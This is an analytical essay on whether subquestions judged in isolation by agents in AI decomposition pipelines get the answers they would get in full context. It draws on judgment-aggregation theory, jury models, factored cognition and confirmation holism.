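# Whether a subquestion judged without its context gets the answer it would get in full context

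## What judging premises separately assumes

Courts, expert committees and, more recently, systems of AI agents often divide a large question into smaller ones. Different people or programs judge the parts, and their judgments determine the answer to the whole. For example, a court deciding whether a defendant owes damages can first ask whether a contract existed and then whether the defendant broke it. Scholars of judgment aggregation, a branch of the mathematical theory of voting, study how a group should combine such yes-or-no judgments. The field began with a puzzle about a court like this one.

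Dividing a question works as intended only if whoever judges a part would give the same answer with the whole question in view. If someone who has read only the evidence on breach would change their answer after reading the rest of the file, combining the separate answers no longer gives what the group would think of the case.

### The contract case

*The Many as One*, by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, describes three judges hearing a breach-of-contract case. Under the legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if the parties had a valid contract and the defendant materially breached it. All three accept the doctrine but disagree about the facts.

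| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court can count these opinions in two ways. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each premise and the court derives the conclusion. Two of three find a valid contract and two of three find a breach, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge decides the case privately and the court counts only the verdicts on liability. Two of three find the defendant not liable, so the defendant wins. Kornhauser and Sager named this conflict the doctrinal paradox. They note that the two procedures give the same result in most cases, but the conflict can arise in any group of three or more whose decision can be split into at least two smaller ones.

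A conflict between the vote on the reasons and the vote on the outcome does not always matter. Kornhauser and Sager also imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. A vote on the reasons (whether quality or convenience should decide, and which place has the better food) would send them to the rib joint, although two of the three want the bistro. Nobody would think the friends should eat ribs, because their choice expresses preferences, and each friend is the authority on her own. A court deciding whether a contract is valid is making a judgment, which can be right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it.

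The premise-based verdict also depends on which propositions the group treats as premises. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* gives the example of an expert committee that considers whether air pollution particle levels exceed 50 micrograms per cubic metre, whether levels that high would raise the risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents face a raised risk. The experts' opinions form the same pattern as the judges'. If the committee votes on the level and on the link between level and disease, it must conclude that residents are at raised risk. If it votes on the level and on the risk, it must conclude that the link does not exist.

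In all these examples, nobody changes their mind. Whichever way the court counts the votes, Judge 2 believes that there was no contract and that there was a breach. The table has one cell for each judge on each issue, so it can't represent a judge whose view of the breach depends on what else the court has asked.

### From the court to a pipeline of agents

Many AI systems now outwardly resemble a court using the premise-based procedure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common design in which one language model, the orchestrator, analyses a task, plans subtasks, sends each to a worker model and merges the results. Such a system is a decomposition pipeline when the subtasks are subquestions and the merged result is an answer. Like the court, it collects separate verdicts on the parts and derives the overall answer from them.

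The closest match in voting theory is what List calls the distributed premise-based procedure. A group splits into subgroups, each of which specialises in one premise and judges only that premise. The majority views of the subgroups then determine the conclusion. List had expert panels and large physics collaborations in mind, but the description also fits a pipeline well, with two differences.

List's subgroups vote on each premise, whereas a pipeline often assigns a single agent to each subquestion, so the outcome depends heavily on which agent gets which. In the contract table, there are six ways to give validity to one judge and breach to another, and the defendant is liable in three of them. Some systems do use several agents per decision. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a version of its system, MAKER, in which agents vote on how to split a task and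 on the candidate solutions. The theory behind it assumes that errors are statistically independent, and the paper treats correlated errors as an open problem. Missing context is likely to produce correlated errors, because ten agents who read the same incomplete instructions all have the same gap.

The other difference, which matters more here, is in what each participant knows. The judges hear the whole case before they vote on anything. The premise-based procedure separates only their votes, so a judge voting on breach still knows about the dispute over validity. A pipeline usually separates the knowledge too. In *AOrchestra* (2026), where an orchestrator creates sub-agents as it needs them, each sub-agent works only from an instruction and a context that the orchestrator has selected. These make up the agent's brief, which is everything it receives with its subquestion. In *Can Small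 Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), sub-agents cannot communicate with one another, and the orchestrator alone is responsible for reasoning about the whole.

The contract table for a pipeline of this kind would be mostly blank. The agents with the validity and breach questions each fill only one cell, and no agent completes a row. Nobody can then use the conclusion-based procedure as a check, because no agent has a view on liability based on its own view of every premise.

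Designers can give each worker the whole problem even when it handles only one part. In *ODSA* (2026), workers keep no memory between calls, but each receives the full problem along with its instruction. One design in the prompts of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives every worker the original question, the full plan and the earlier results, and tells it to perform only its own step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a description of its own research system that tasks are a poor fit for several agents when all the agents must share the same context, but designers must still work out which tasks those are.

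### Four meanings of independence

Judging premises separately seems to assume that they are independent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* also includes a prompt for a planner that splits a question into subtasks for parallel workers, and one of its rules is "Tasks must be independent." The prompt doesn't define the word, but because the workers run in parallel, it presumably means that no task has to wait for another's output, which is a condition on the order of work. The literature on group judgment and on evidence uses the word in other ways, and it is easy to establish one kind of independence and then rely on another.

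**Proposition-wise independence** is a rule for the aggregator, the procedure that turns individual judgments into a group judgment. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, in *A weakening of independence in judgment aggregation*, say roughly that the group's judgment on one issue should not depend on what its members think about another. More exactly, if every member's verdict on a proposition is the same in two patterns of opinion, the group's verdict on it must be the same in both. A court that settles validity by a majority vote on validity obeys the rule. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, impose it on premises only, since a group that obeyed it everywhere could not derive its conclusions from its premises. The rule places no condition on how members arrive at their verdicts.

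Premises are **logically independent** when every combination of yes and no answers to them is consistent. Whether they are independent can depend on fine points of wording. Dietrich and Mongin consider the premises "a" and "if a then b". In elementary logic, a conditional with a false first part counts as true, so nobody can consistently reject both premises. Under most formal accounts of the everyday "if", a person can reject both, and the premises are independent. The contract case also depends on wording. Judge 2 finds a breach but no contract, which is consistent only if "breach" means that the defendant fell short of what the document promised, whether or not the document was binding.

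Two premises have **evidential independence** when learning about one gives no reason to change one's credence, or degree of confidence, in the other. For example, if breach is evidentially independent of contract validity, the probability of breach given a valid contract equals the overall probability of breach. Logically independent premises are often not evidentially independent. If one witness testifies both that the parties signed and that the goods came late, proof that she lied about the signature should lower confidence in the late delivery, even though either premise could still be true or false regardless of the other.

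A pipeline needs **context invariance**, which is a property of the judge. It holds when the answer an agent gives after seeing only the brief (its isolated judgment) agrees with the answer it would give if it also saw the whole problem (its in-context judgment).

The first three kinds of independence can all hold while context invariance fails, as an invented case shows. A buyer sues a supplier of machine parts. Whether the contract is valid depends on whether the buyer's manager had authority to sign it, and whether it was breached depends on whether the parts arrived late. Every combination of answers is possible, and knowing whether the manager had authority gives no evidence about the delivery date. The pipeline's verdict on breach depends only on one agent's answer to that question. The agent reads a smudged delivery note, becomes about 70% confident that the parts were late, and answers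 yes. If the agent saw the whole file, it would also learn that a finding of breach will bankrupt the supplier. It would be just as confident that the parts were late, but it would require more certainty before answering yes, so it would answer no.

Context invariance can also hold without evidential independence. In the earlier example, the same witness testified on both points. If the brief on breach already contains all her testimony and the proof that she lied, the agent may well give the same answer with or without the rest of the file.

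### Dietrich's assumption about changing agendas

A version of context invariance appears as a premise in proofs about judgment aggregation. An agenda is the list of propositions on which a group votes, and theorists worry about chairs who manipulate it. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, the economist Dietrich (2016) imagines the chair of a central bank's board who wants the board to find that prices will rise. Two of its three members believe they will not, so the chair replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. A different majority approves each, and the two answers together entail that prices will rise. A decomposition pipeline also replaces a question with subquestions every time it runs, though not to manipulate the result.

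Proposition-wise independence does not stop this manoeuvre, because the chair removed the question at issue. But Dietrich (2006) argues in *Judgment aggregation* that if a proposition stays on the agenda and the group follows this rule, adding or removing other propositions cannot reverse the group's verdict on it.

Dietrich's argument explicitly assumes that each person holds a complete and consistent set of judgments on any agenda, and that each person's sets for any two agendas are consistent with each other. Suppose "the defendant was in breach" is on two agendas. Completeness requires each judge to answer yes or no both times, and consistency across the agendas requires the two answers to match. Dietrich also assumes that the group uses the same voting method for the proposition on either agenda, and by independence the result depends only on the votes on that proposition. Since those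 votes are the same on both agendas, the group reaches the same verdict.

Without the assumption about individuals, the protection disappears. Suppose judge 2 finds a breach when breach is the only question before the court, but finds none when validity is also on the agenda, reasoning that nobody can break a contract that never existed. The other two judges vote as before. The court then finds a breach by two votes to one on the short agenda, and no breach by two to one on the long agenda. Both times it decided the question by a majority of the votes on breach alone, so it obeyed proposition-wise independence.

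In the 2016 paper, Dietrich builds the assumption into his notation. He starts from the judgments a person would hold on the two agendas combined, then derives the judgments that person submits on each agenda by deleting those about anything not on it. A smaller agenda can therefore remove some of a person's answers but never change the ones that remain. He calls this an implicit idea of the model and adds that people who violate it would create further sources of manipulation, which he does not model.

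Context invariance is this same assumption applied to an agent whose agenda has a single item. The assumption is stronger for such an agent than for Dietrich's voters. It is a mild idealisation for a central bank's board, whose members still know what they knew about the economy after the chair strikes a question from the agenda, but a substantial empirical claim about a pipeline, because a worker never reads what the orchestrator leaves out of its brief.

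### Context invariance, and four ways it can fail

Write B for the brief that goes with a subquestion q, and W for the whole problem, including the other subquestions and their evidence. Write J(q | B) for an agent's isolated judgment and J(q | B, W) for the in-context judgment of the same agent. The agent is context-invariant on q, relative to B and W, when

J(q | B) = J(q | B, W).

A language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the test compares its probability of answering yes with the context and without it. If the answers are credences, the tester has to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement.

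The definition compares the answer an agent gives from a brief with the answer the same agent gives in full context. A disagreement between a specialist and a generalist is no evidence against context invariance, because the two might disagree just as much if both had read everything. Invariance also depends on the brief, so an agent that fails with a thin brief may pass with a fuller one. It does not require accuracy, so an agent that gives the same wrong answer about the breach with and without the full file is still invariant.

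If every agent gives the same answer to its subquestion with or without the full context, the pipeline reaches the same conclusion it would have reached from in-context judgments, because the derivation uses the same inputs. A single different answer may not change the conclusion. For example, if the court finds that there was no valid contract, the defendant is not liable, so a different answer about breach has no effect. But small failure rates compound. If each of twenty isolated judgments independently had a 5% chance of differing from its in-context counterpart, all twenty would match only about 36% of the time.

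A rough model helps to sort the failures. An agent answers yes when its evidence makes it confident enough in what it takes the question to mean, though features that should not count may also sway its answer. Seeing the whole problem can change how the agent interprets the question, what evidence it has, how confident it is, how much confidence it requires to say yes, and how much those features sway it.

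A subquestion may mean something different when it is judged without its context. Judge 2's change of vote was a failure of this kind. Read alone, "Was there a breach?" sounds like a question about whether the defendant did what the document said, but next to a dispute over validity, it sounds like a question about a binding obligation. Both answers may be correct, and the error occurs when the pipeline uses the answer to one question as the answer to the other.

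An agent judging one subquestion may lack evidence that was filed under another. For example, the papers on the manager's authority might include an email in which the buyer agreed to a later delivery date. If whoever divided the case filed those papers under validity, the agent judging breach would never see the email. That agent might then answer wrongly even though it understood the question and reasoned well from the evidence it had.

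The agent's standard for saying yes may differ when a question is judged without its context, as it did with the smudged delivery note. A credence of 70% is enough if the agent says yes to anything more likely than not, but not if it requires 80%. A pipeline that passes on only "yes" or "no" hides this failure. Passing on the credence would show that the agent's view of the facts had not changed.

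Irrelevant features of the whole case may also sway the agent. When judging the date the parts arrived, it may favor the buyer because the buyer is a sympathetic family firm, or it may already have decided that the supplier ought to pay and read the delivery note accordingly. Neither consideration bears on the date. A fuller brief can help by supplying a missing email, fixing the meaning of "breach" or stating the standard of proof, but here the extra material biases the agent, and an agent that saw less would judge the date better.

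## The case for judging each premise on its own

A group can have good reasons to decide each premise separately even if none of its members is biased. The oldest reasons come from law, because a court has to explain its decisions as well as make them.

### Courts that give reasons

In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) treat appellate judges like race stewards ruling on whether one jockey cut off another. The stewards' votes are useful as evidence of what happened on the track. If judges' votes are evidence too, and each judge is reasonably competent, a larger court should decide better. But a vote on liability alone discards some of that evidence. In the contract case, Judge 2 finds a breach but votes for the defendant, so that finding is counted only if the court votes issue by issue.

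Courts also differ from juries in giving reasons. *Deciding Together* (Kornhauser 2015) points out that reasons make a court accountable to the parties and to any reviewing court, and let a decision affect later cases. If the court in the contract case counts only verdicts, the defendant wins by two votes to one, but one judge in the majority thinks there was no contract and the other thinks there was no breach. The next business to sign the same document can't learn from that decision whether the document is binding, but it could learn this from an issue-by-issue vote.

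Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that neither voting issue by issue nor voting on the whole case is always superior, and that a case should not be decided by a voting method nobody thought about. They propose a "metavote", in which the judges discuss and then vote on how to count their votes. The judges would consider whether the outcome or the rationale matters more, how serious the consequences are, how the decision affects the management of the court and of the courts below it, and whether the issues are independent. Judges who found that their view of the breach depended on their view of the contract could therefore choose to count verdicts on the whole case. The court would thus consider context invariance case by case. A pipeline has no equivalent step, because the orchestrator divides the question before any worker reads a brief.

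In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Philip Pettit asks whether a democracy should demand good reasoning from each member separately or from the group as a whole. According to Kornhauser and Sager, he answers that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to the propositions that dictate the decision and members had a proper chance to contest those propositions. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain in *Democracy and Argument* that a vote on the premises makes them public, so a citizen can challenge the conclusion by challenging a premise. For example, a defendant who loses under the premise-based procedure knows that the court found a valid contract and a breach, and can appeal against either finding.

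This accountability has a drawback, as a case in Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* shows. An appellant must get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three believe that the law requires a retrial, but a court that votes on each ground separately rejects both grounds and denies the retrial. Pettit can reply that the court couldn't defend either ground for a retrial as its own. Kornhauser and Sager object that in such cases a group can be consistent about its reasons or about its outcomes, but not about both. The ideal of a group that reasons like a single person therefore doesn't show which kind of consistency the group should give up.

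Pettit's argument, even if correct, is about which votes the group should count. It would be just as strong if members would have voted differently after hearing only half the debate. It even gives some reason not to judge premises in isolation, because people can hardly contest a premise properly unless they know what the group will use it for.

### Dietrich's theorem on premises

The mathematical argument starts from an impossibility theorem that Dietrich proved in 2006. It covers a broad class of agendas and any group rule that allows members to hold any consistent and complete opinions, always returns consistent and complete group judgments, and does not return the same judgments whatever the members think. If such a rule also satisfies proposition-wise independence on everything the group votes on, it makes one member a dictator, whose opinions the group always copies.

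Dietrich proposes applying independence only to the premises, which permits the premise-based procedure. The procedure always gives a consistent result if the premises are logically independent, because no combination of majority verdicts on them can be contradictory. Validity and breach are logically independent in the contract case, but if the court also treated liability as a premise, its three majority verdicts would contradict the doctrine that all the judges accept. Dietrich also shows that, when the number of voters is odd and the premises settle everything on the agenda, majority voting on premises is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all premises alike, never turn against a premise because it gained a supporter, and return consistent and complete judgments whatever opinions the voters hold.

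The theorem takes each judge's finished set of opinions as given. It holds regardless of how much of the file, if any, the judges have read, so it does not support context invariance.

Dietrich also leaves open how a group should choose its premises, and calls the question practically important. The choice includes how finely to divide them. Suppose the retrial question is one premise in a larger decision. If the court votes on whether there is any ground for a retrial, the answer is yes by two to one, but if it votes on each ground separately, the answer is no. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this the instability of the premise-based procedure. The judges hold the same opinions in both votes, so a pipeline could reach opposite conclusions depending on how finely the orchestrator splits the question, even if every agent is perfectly context-invariant.

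### How often each procedure finds the truth

Another argument for judging premises separately is that it gets more answers right. This argument builds on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if an odd number of voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right about a proposition, and they err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

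Bovens and Rabinowicz apply the theorem to a university department voting on tenure. A candidate deserves tenure if and only if both their teaching and their research are good enough. Suppose there are three voters, each with a 70% chance of judging the teaching correctly and the same chance for the research. All three are right about the teaching with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. Under the premise-based procedure, the department is right about both teaching and research with probability 0.784 squared, or about 61.5%.

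Under the conclusion-based procedure, each of the three voters has a 49% chance (0.7 squared) of being right about both premises, and the chance that at least two of them are is about 48.5%. Bovens and Rabinowicz call a correct decision that rests on correct premises right "for the right reasons". By this standard the premise-based procedure is never worse, because a majority that is right about both premises is also a majority that is right about each.

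If only the decision matters, the result is less clear. An unworthy candidate can lose for the wrong reasons, for example when a voter wrongly approves the teaching and wrongly rejects the research. The conclusion-based procedure benefits more from such accidents. The formulas in *Democracy and Argument* give these chances of a correct decision for three voters who are 70% reliable:

| Share of candidates who meet each standard | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
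|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 69.7% | 63.3% |

The premise-based procedure outperforms the conclusion-based procedure in most conditions, though the latter does better in small groups of less competent voters when few candidates deserve tenure.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think the comparison of how often each procedure is right for the right reasons was unfair. The version of the model they discuss, the fuller one in Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), counts the rival procedure as wrong whenever no set of opinions has an absolute majority. Hartmann and Sprenger replace that procedure with a rule that adopts the complete set of opinions with the most supporters and breaks ties by a fixed order of voters. For the three voters above, this rule is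 right about both premises 56.5% of the time, which reduces the premise-based procedure's lead from 13 percentage points to 5.

They then prove that the premise-based procedure is more likely to get every premise right than any other "unbiased" rule, for groups of any size, provided that each voter is right more often than not. A rule is unbiased if reversing everyone's answer on a premise always reverses the group's answer on it. This excludes, for instance, a rule that requires more than a simple majority to find a breach. They first assume that all combinations of answers are equally likely beforehand. The votes are then the only evidence, and because errors on different premises are independent, the most probable combination is the majority's answer on each premise. They then show that an unbiased rule's reliability does not depend on how likely each combination was beforehand, so the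 ranking holds in general.

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that good teaching and good research are equally common and evidentially independent. Hartmann and Sprenger drop both conditions, but still assume that a voter who is wrong about one premise is no more likely to be wrong about another. A witness who lies about both the signature and the delivery would violate this assumption, since a judge who believes her about one will probably believe her about the other. In the extreme case, where each voter is right about both premises or wrong about both, all three procedures get both premises right 78.4% of the time, so voting on premises no longer has an advantage.

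Without the assumption of evidential independence, the premise-based procedure can also select an improbable combination of answers. Suppose that two premises are each true half the time but have the same truth value in 95% of cases. Three voters, each right 70% of the time, vote 3–0 for the first premise and 2–1 against the second. The premise-based procedure accepts the first and rejects the second. By Bayes' rule, that combination has a probability of about 9%, against 76% for both premises being true. The theorem still holds, because a rule that used the known connection between the premises would count as biased. It shows that the premise-based procedure is the best of the rules that ignore that connection.

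Neither model tests context invariance. Both assume that a voter is equally competent under every procedure, so separating the questions cannot affect how well people answer them. This assumption is slightly weaker than context invariance, since an agent could give different answers in isolation and still be right as often, but the result is sensitive to it. If voters who saw only their own part were right 67% of the time instead of 70%, the premise-based procedure would get both premises right 55.5% of the time, and Hartmann and Sprenger's rival rule, used by voters who saw everything, would do better.

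The gain also comes entirely from having several voters on each premise. If two agents, each 70% reliable, judge one premise apiece, they get both right 49% of the time, the same as one such agent judging both.

### Factored cognition

Pipeline designers also isolate their agents because some problems are too big for any one agent. *Factored Cognition*, a project description from the research organisation Ought, asks whether many people who don't know the big picture can solve hard problems through small, "mostly context-free" contributions.

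The case begins with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each and return their answers immediately. The copies add 25 hours of work. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the second layer adds another 2,500 hours. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes, so nobody can finish a file that takes an hour to read. Each task therefore has to make sense to someone who has not seen most of the problem.

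Ought wants the tasks to be small because a model can learn far more easily from many examples of 15 minutes' work than from a few examples of a year's work. Developers can record what people do in short, explicit steps, train a model to imitate them, and then apply the model repeatedly. This is a central part of iterated distillation and amplification, an approach to AI alignment proposed by Paul Christiano.

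The factored cognition hypothesis is that enough hard questions can be divided into self-contained ones for this to work. It is weaker than the claim that any subquestion an orchestrator writes will be context-invariant, because it requires only that a good division exists and that someone can find it. The word "mostly" also allows for some dependence, and an agent higher up can notice a strange answer and ask again. Even so, the hypothesis is close to the claim that designers can arrange for context invariance. The thought experiment shows how much they would gain if the hypothesis were true, but gives no evidence for it. Ought presented it as an open question and later tested it by having people evaluate arguments about movie reviews.

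### A judge who cannot see the conclusion

Judging a premise without its context may also improve the judgment, because someone who doesn't know what an answer will be used for has less reason to distort it.

The clearest danger is deliberate misreporting. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that under the premise-based procedure, people can vote against a premise they accept in order to defeat a conclusion they reject. In the contract case, Judge 2 could vote "no breach" despite having found one. The court would then find no breach by two to one, and the defendant would win, which Judge 2 thinks is the right outcome. Dietrich shows that people cannot gain by misreporting if they care only about the group's verdict on a premise, but Judge 2 cares about the verdict on liability. A judge who sees only the delivery records and does not know how the other issues stand cannot tell which answer would help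 the defendant.

An agent can also distort an answer unintentionally. For example, an agent that has already decided the supplier should pay may read a smudged date as a late one. Hiding the rest of the case removes this bias too, as long as the agent can't guess what was hidden. But a question such as "Did the parts arrive after 1 March?" may reveal a lot about the lawsuit.

Limiting what each person takes into account can help even when everyone is honest and unbiased. Kornhauser describes jurors who share the same initial belief about a defendant and each receive one private clue. Suppose five jurors start out 80% confident that the defendant did the act, and each clue is right 70% of the time. A juror whose clue suggests he didn't is still 63% confident that he did, so she votes that he did it. If all five clues suggest he didn't, all five jurors still vote that he did, although the combined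 clues lower the probability to about 5%. The jury would do better if each juror reported only which way her clue pointed and the jury combined the reports with the initial belief. A pipeline could do the same by leaving shared background out of every brief and considering it once, at the end.

These arguments support isolation only where context invariance fails. If Judge 2 would give the same answer about the breach after seeing the whole case, hiding the rest of the case does not improve that answer. A designer therefore cannot defend the same brief by saying both that the agent would have answered the same way with full context and that hiding the rest improved its answer. The second defence also requires that the hidden material would only have misled the agent. Withholding the file on validity stops the agent from learning that the buyer is a sympathetic family firm, but it also hides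 the email agreeing to a later delivery date if that email is in the same file.

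## The objection from confirmation holism

The agent that judged the delivery date went wrong because someone had filed the email about it only under validity. A more careful clerk would have put a copy in both files, but confirmation holists give a reason to think that careful filing will not always be enough. In their view, evidence bears on a hypothesis only together with other beliefs, which may belong to any part of the problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem first made this argument about experiments in physics, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

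### Duhem on experiments in physics

The physiologist Claude Bernard told experimenters to set their theories aside in the laboratory. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrates the rule with a physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the back roots carry sensation. When he cuts a front root, he must record every twitch, including any that his theory did not predict, and his report must not reveal which theory he prefers. A court asks for much the same discipline when it hides the rest of the case from whoever judges the breach.

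Duhem thinks this rule is hard to follow in physiology but at least makes sense there. Nobody can follow it in physics, because a physicist can't adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without theory. A physiologist who uses a thermometer also relies on physics, but he can take the physics on trust, whereas a physicist may be testing the theories that explain how his instruments work.

One of Duhem's examples concerns polarised light. F. E. Neumann held that its vibrations run parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam reflected from glass should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that their average kinetic energy measures the brightness of the light, and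 that a photographic plate reacts more strongly to brighter light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using potential energy as the measure of brightness instead.

A hypothesis generally yields a prediction only when a physicist combines it with auxiliary assumptions, the background beliefs needed to connect it to an observation. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but we can't deduce which. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) gives separate numbers to two claims in Duhem's summary of this point: that a physicist can only ever test a group of hypotheses, and that a failed prediction does not show which member of the group to change.

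Duhem applied this to a famous experiment by Foucault, who found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's optics, which treated light as a stream of particles, implied the opposite. Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought the result would conclusively refute the particle hypothesis. Duhem argued that it refuted Newton's system as a whole, including his assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles, and that physicists who cared enough could probably have built a particle theory that fitted the result. The result also didn't prove that light is a wave in the ether, since there could be possibilities nobody had listed. Maxwell later proposed one, that light is an electrical disturbance.

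An experiment may fail to refute a hypothesis conclusively even though no acceptable change to other assumptions would rescue it. Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's position therefore doesn't imply that a physicist can save any hypothesis, contrary to Adolf Grünbaum's reading.

Duhem compares two ways of finding a fault. A watchmaker takes a stopped watch apart and examines the wheels one at a time. A doctor can't dissect the patient, so has to work out what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body. Duhem thinks a physicist with a failing theory is in the doctor's position. The designer of a decomposition pipeline hopes to judge each subquestion separately, as the watchmaker examines each wheel.

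Duhem's argument concerns experiments that test a theory. He sets aside those that merely apply one, such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb. The measurement relies on a great deal of physics, but nobody is disputing that physics. Many subquestions are like this. Anyone who reads a delivery note assumes that warehouses usually write the correct date, and in most lawsuits neither side disputes this. The assumption causes trouble for isolated judgment only if the rest of the file gives a reason to doubt it, for example if the papers on validity show that this warehouse backdated documents.

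### Quine and Fodor

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, attacks the idea that each statement has its own set of experiences that would confirm it and another set that would count against it. Some earlier empiricists had hoped to translate every meaningful statement into statements about immediate experience, and Rudolf Carnap made the most serious attempt in a 1928 book. As Quine describes it, Carnap's method assigned qualities to points in space and time so that the overall picture came out as simple as possible. Whether a point had a given quality therefore depended on everything else in the picture, so no statement about a single point could be translated on its own.

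Quine concluded that our statements about the external world face experience "only as a corporate body". He compared knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with it, people have to change some statements, but they have a wide choice of which ones. They can keep any statement by changing enough others, pleading hallucination if necessary. They can also give up any statement, including a law of logic. To simplify quantum mechanics, some physicists had proposed dropping the law that every statement is either true or false.

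This goes well beyond Duhem, and Gillies treats the two men's theses separately before suggesting how to combine them. But Quine says some experiences would lead us to revise only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street and a few related ones. He attributes this to our habit of disturbing our beliefs as little as possible. Still, in practice some evidence changes our beliefs about one small topic and almost nothing else. In 1991 he called his claim that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science "needlessly strong". Most readers have taken that as a retreat, but Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine's view never changed.

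The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related claim about individual minds in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which distinguished perception from thought. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The lines look different in length even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, infers that the system that judges the lines cannot use everything the person knows. He calls such a system encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* explains the term to mean that the data that can bear on a perceptual hypothesis include much less than the organism may know. Fodor saw a benefit in encapsulation, remarking that "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." An agent that receives only a brief is encapsulated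 in a similar sense, though by design rather than by biology.

According to Fodor, thinking is different. A chess player's move depends on what she believes about the position, good play and her opponent, and on whether she wants to win. Fodor holds that the higher a mental process is, the more it combines information from apparently unrelated subjects, and that thinking resembles scientific discovery in this respect. In his 1983 book he says that any established fact in science may turn out to bear on any hypothesis, so even botany could in principle be relevant to astronomy. Deciding whether a contract is valid is thinking, so if Fodor is right, no one can guarantee in advance that a brief contains everything relevant.

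However, "may bear" is weaker than "does bear", and people may not use all the connections available to them. In a commentary called *Too little and too latent* (1985), the psychologist John Morton objects that Fodor believes in the integrity of his own belief system, which Morton says he can't attribute to his. If Morton is right about himself, an agent could read the whole file and still fail to connect the email with the delivery date.

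### A strong thesis and a weak one

The objection to judging a subquestion in isolation could rest on a strong thesis or a weak one. The strong thesis is that no premise has evidence of its own, so only a whole body of belief can be confirmed or disconfirmed. The weak thesis is that the evidence for a premise is often found in another part of the problem.

The strong thesis applies equally to judgments made with and without context, even though it sounds more damaging to a pipeline. If the unit of evidence is the whole of science, a judge who has read every paper in the lawsuit is hardly better off than one who has read only the delivery records, since both have seen a tiny part of the whole. Both also have much the same background knowledge, such as how calendars work and how businesses keep records, and it supplies most of the auxiliary assumptions they need. The strong thesis could therefore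 be true even if every agent in the pipeline were perfectly context-invariant, as long as nothing in the rest of the file gave them reason to revise those assumptions.

It also doesn't follow from Duhem's argument. Duhem shows that a hypothesis doesn't entail a prediction without auxiliary assumptions. But someone who is 80% confident in those assumptions can still work out how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and then adjust their confidence in that one hypothesis. A follower of Quine may answer that the 80% comes from the person's other beliefs. That is correct, but everyone's figures come from their other beliefs, so it gives no reason to isolate anyone or to trust one person over another.

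The weak thesis is enough for the objection because it implies that context invariance will often fail. It still allows some questions to have nearly all their evidence nearby, as in Quine's example of the brick houses. How often the evidence lies elsewhere varies by problem, so we can't tell from holism alone whether a given pipeline works.

### Evidence about the conclusion

The weak thesis can be true even of premises that are evidentially independent. In the lawsuit, let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the supplier breached it". The supplier is liable if both are true, so let r be "p and q". The contract papers support a credence of 0.7 in p, and the delivery records support the same credence in q. Since p and q are independent, the credence in r is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

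Suppose the buyer also holds legal insurance, and the insurer, after studying all the papers, refused to pay for the lawsuit. This insurer refuses 90% of bad claims and 10% of good ones, and its decision depends only on whether the claim is good. The refusal, E, is therefore nine times as probable if r is false as if r is true. To update on E, we multiply the credence in each combination that makes r false by nine, leave the remaining one unchanged, and divide each result by the new total, 5.08.

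| Valid contract? | Breach? | Credence before E | After multiplying | Credence after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.21 | 1.89 | 0.37 |
| No | Yes | 0.21 | 1.89 | 0.37 |
| No | No | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The credence in r falls from 0.49 to about 0.10. The credence in p is the sum of the top two rows, so it falls from 0.70 to about 0.47, and the credence in q falls by the same amount. An agent that accepts any proposition it considers more likely than not will accept p if it sees only the contract papers, but reject p if it also sees the delivery records and the refusal.

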